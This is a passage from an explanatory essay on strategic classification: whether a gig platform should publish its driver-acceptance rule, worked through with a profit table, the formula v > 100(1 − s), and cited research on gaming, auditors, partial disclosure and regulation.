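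If the platform publishes this rule, the unskilled drivers fill in their profiles too. If the platform then changes nothing, its profit falls to zero. It can instead require a training course, which makes every driver who takes it more valuable to the platform. The result depends on how much the course costs the drivers and how much value it adds.

| Rule | Cost of the course (skilled / unskilled) | Value added per driver | Who takes it | Platform's profit | Gain of a skilled driver | Gain of an unskilled driver |
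|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | – | – | Nobody | 5,000 | 300 | 0 |
| Published | 200 / 400 | 40 | Skilled drivers | 7,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Published | 200 / 250 | 40 | Everyone | 4,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Published | 50 / 100 | 60 | Everyone | 6,000 | 250 | 200 |

If the course is too expensive for unskilled drivers, it separates the two groups as well as the profile did, and the platform also gets better drivers. If everyone takes it, the platform has to admit everyone. Let s be the share of skilled drivers and v the value that the course adds. The platform's profit per driver is then s(100 + v) + (1 − s)(v − 100), compared with 100s under the secret rule. Publishing is therefore better for the platform if

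v > 100(1 − s)

The course has to add more than 50 euros if half the drivers are skilled, but 30 euros is enough if 70 per cent are. If drivers can buy the certificate without learning anything, v is zero and publishing never pays.

Wang and colleagues prove similar results for their more general model. They also find that a firm can have more reason to publish when the feature people can fake is a good predictor. The example shows why, since no skilled driver has any reason to take the course as long as a full profile is enough to get the premium trips.

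The managed agents often lose when the owner gains. In the second row of the table, the platform makes 2,000 euros more and every skilled driver is 200 euros worse off, because they now pay to prove what the platform already knew. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish, the applicants would prefer secrecy. The last row is an exception, because the drivers as a group gain too. According to earlier work summarised in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), rules that resist gaming force even qualified people to spend effort on qualifying, and differences in people's ability to game lead to unfair results. So workers who demand that a rule be published should want to know what the operator will replace it with.

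These models assume that the owner knows how much value a response adds, which is often the hardest part. For example, drivers who chose to take the course may already have been better drivers. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* proves that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. However, *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) points out that an owner can learn about these causes by trying different rules and observing people's responses and outcomes.

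### Rules that keep changing

Secrecy may also backfire when the owner keeps updating the rule, as Uber does with its value network. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, where a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight older rules get. In one of its results, hiding the rule multiplies the bound on the owner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

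This is probably because an owner who hides the rule has less influence over how people respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds something similar for owners who choose partly at random. They should hide their random choices from a pure opponent, but they do better to reveal them to strategic agents, because the two sides' interests partly coincide. Both results concern the worst case, so they show that secrecy isn't always the safer choice, but not that a typical platform would make fewer mistakes if it published its rule.

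### Agents, auditors and the public

Operators sometimes treat disclosure as all or nothing, but the objections to it depend on who gets the rule.

| Who gets the rule | Gaming | Lost performance | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed agents | A problem for inputs they can fake cheaply | A problem if they need a rule simple enough to follow | A problem if many of them get the whole rule |
| An auditor | A problem only if the auditor leaks the rule | Hardly a problem, since the auditor can study the network | A problem that confidentiality can mostly solve |
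| The public | A problem, and customers and competitors can join in | The same as for the managed agents | A problem in full |

Operators have the least reason to keep a policy secret from auditors. An auditor doesn't drive for the platform, so she can't gain from knowing the acceptance threshold. She also has the time and training to examine a complicated policy, so the operator doesn't have to give up a better-performing network to make the policy readable for her. But auditing can't replace disclosure to the drivers, because an auditor may find the rule reasonable overall and never learn that one driver's phone was broken.

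An operator can explain a driver's own case to her without publishing the entire rule, for example by telling her that she would have received offers if she had accepted five more trips. This limits gaming unless drivers pool their answers, and among thousands of drivers, some will. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) notes that for the most consequential decisions, a rule revealed to some users can leak to the entire market. An operator that tells all its drivers the rule should therefore expect the public to know it soon.

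The same is partly true of rules that the operator never reveals. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) quotes a warning from the paper by Hardt and colleagues that introduced strategic classification: "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Rules can leak, and outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions. People tend to know part of a rule and act on that part. This weakens the operator's objection, because a published rule should be compared with one that people half know. Partial knowledge may also be unfair, since drivers with time to read forums will know more than the others.

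Regulators also have reason to doubt what operators tell them about gaming. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers who benefit from secrecy are likely to overstate the risk of gaming, since secrecy also hides their mistakes and biases. They may even choose a technically opaque system when a transparent one would perform nearly as well.

A regulator could instead ask the operator to estimate the most performance it could lose by publishing its rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* proposes comparing the best secret rule, assuming that nobody manipulates it, with the best published rule after people have responded to it. The difference is an upper limit on the loss, because people will manipulate the secret rule to some extent too. In the third row of the table, the loss would be at most 1,000 euros a month. The operator can estimate this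 limit without revealing the rule if it first measures how hard each input is to change.

Such an estimate could also show which inputs cause the problem. In the example, the platform could publish that it values training and tell only the auditor that it also looks at profiles. That would protect the profile signal, which is easy to fake, but a driver turned down because of her profile wouldn't learn the real reason. The Platform Work Directive would entitle her to that reason if the profile was one of the main parameters. The platform would then have to let the signal lose its value, which Wang and colleagues think firms should often be willing to do anyway.
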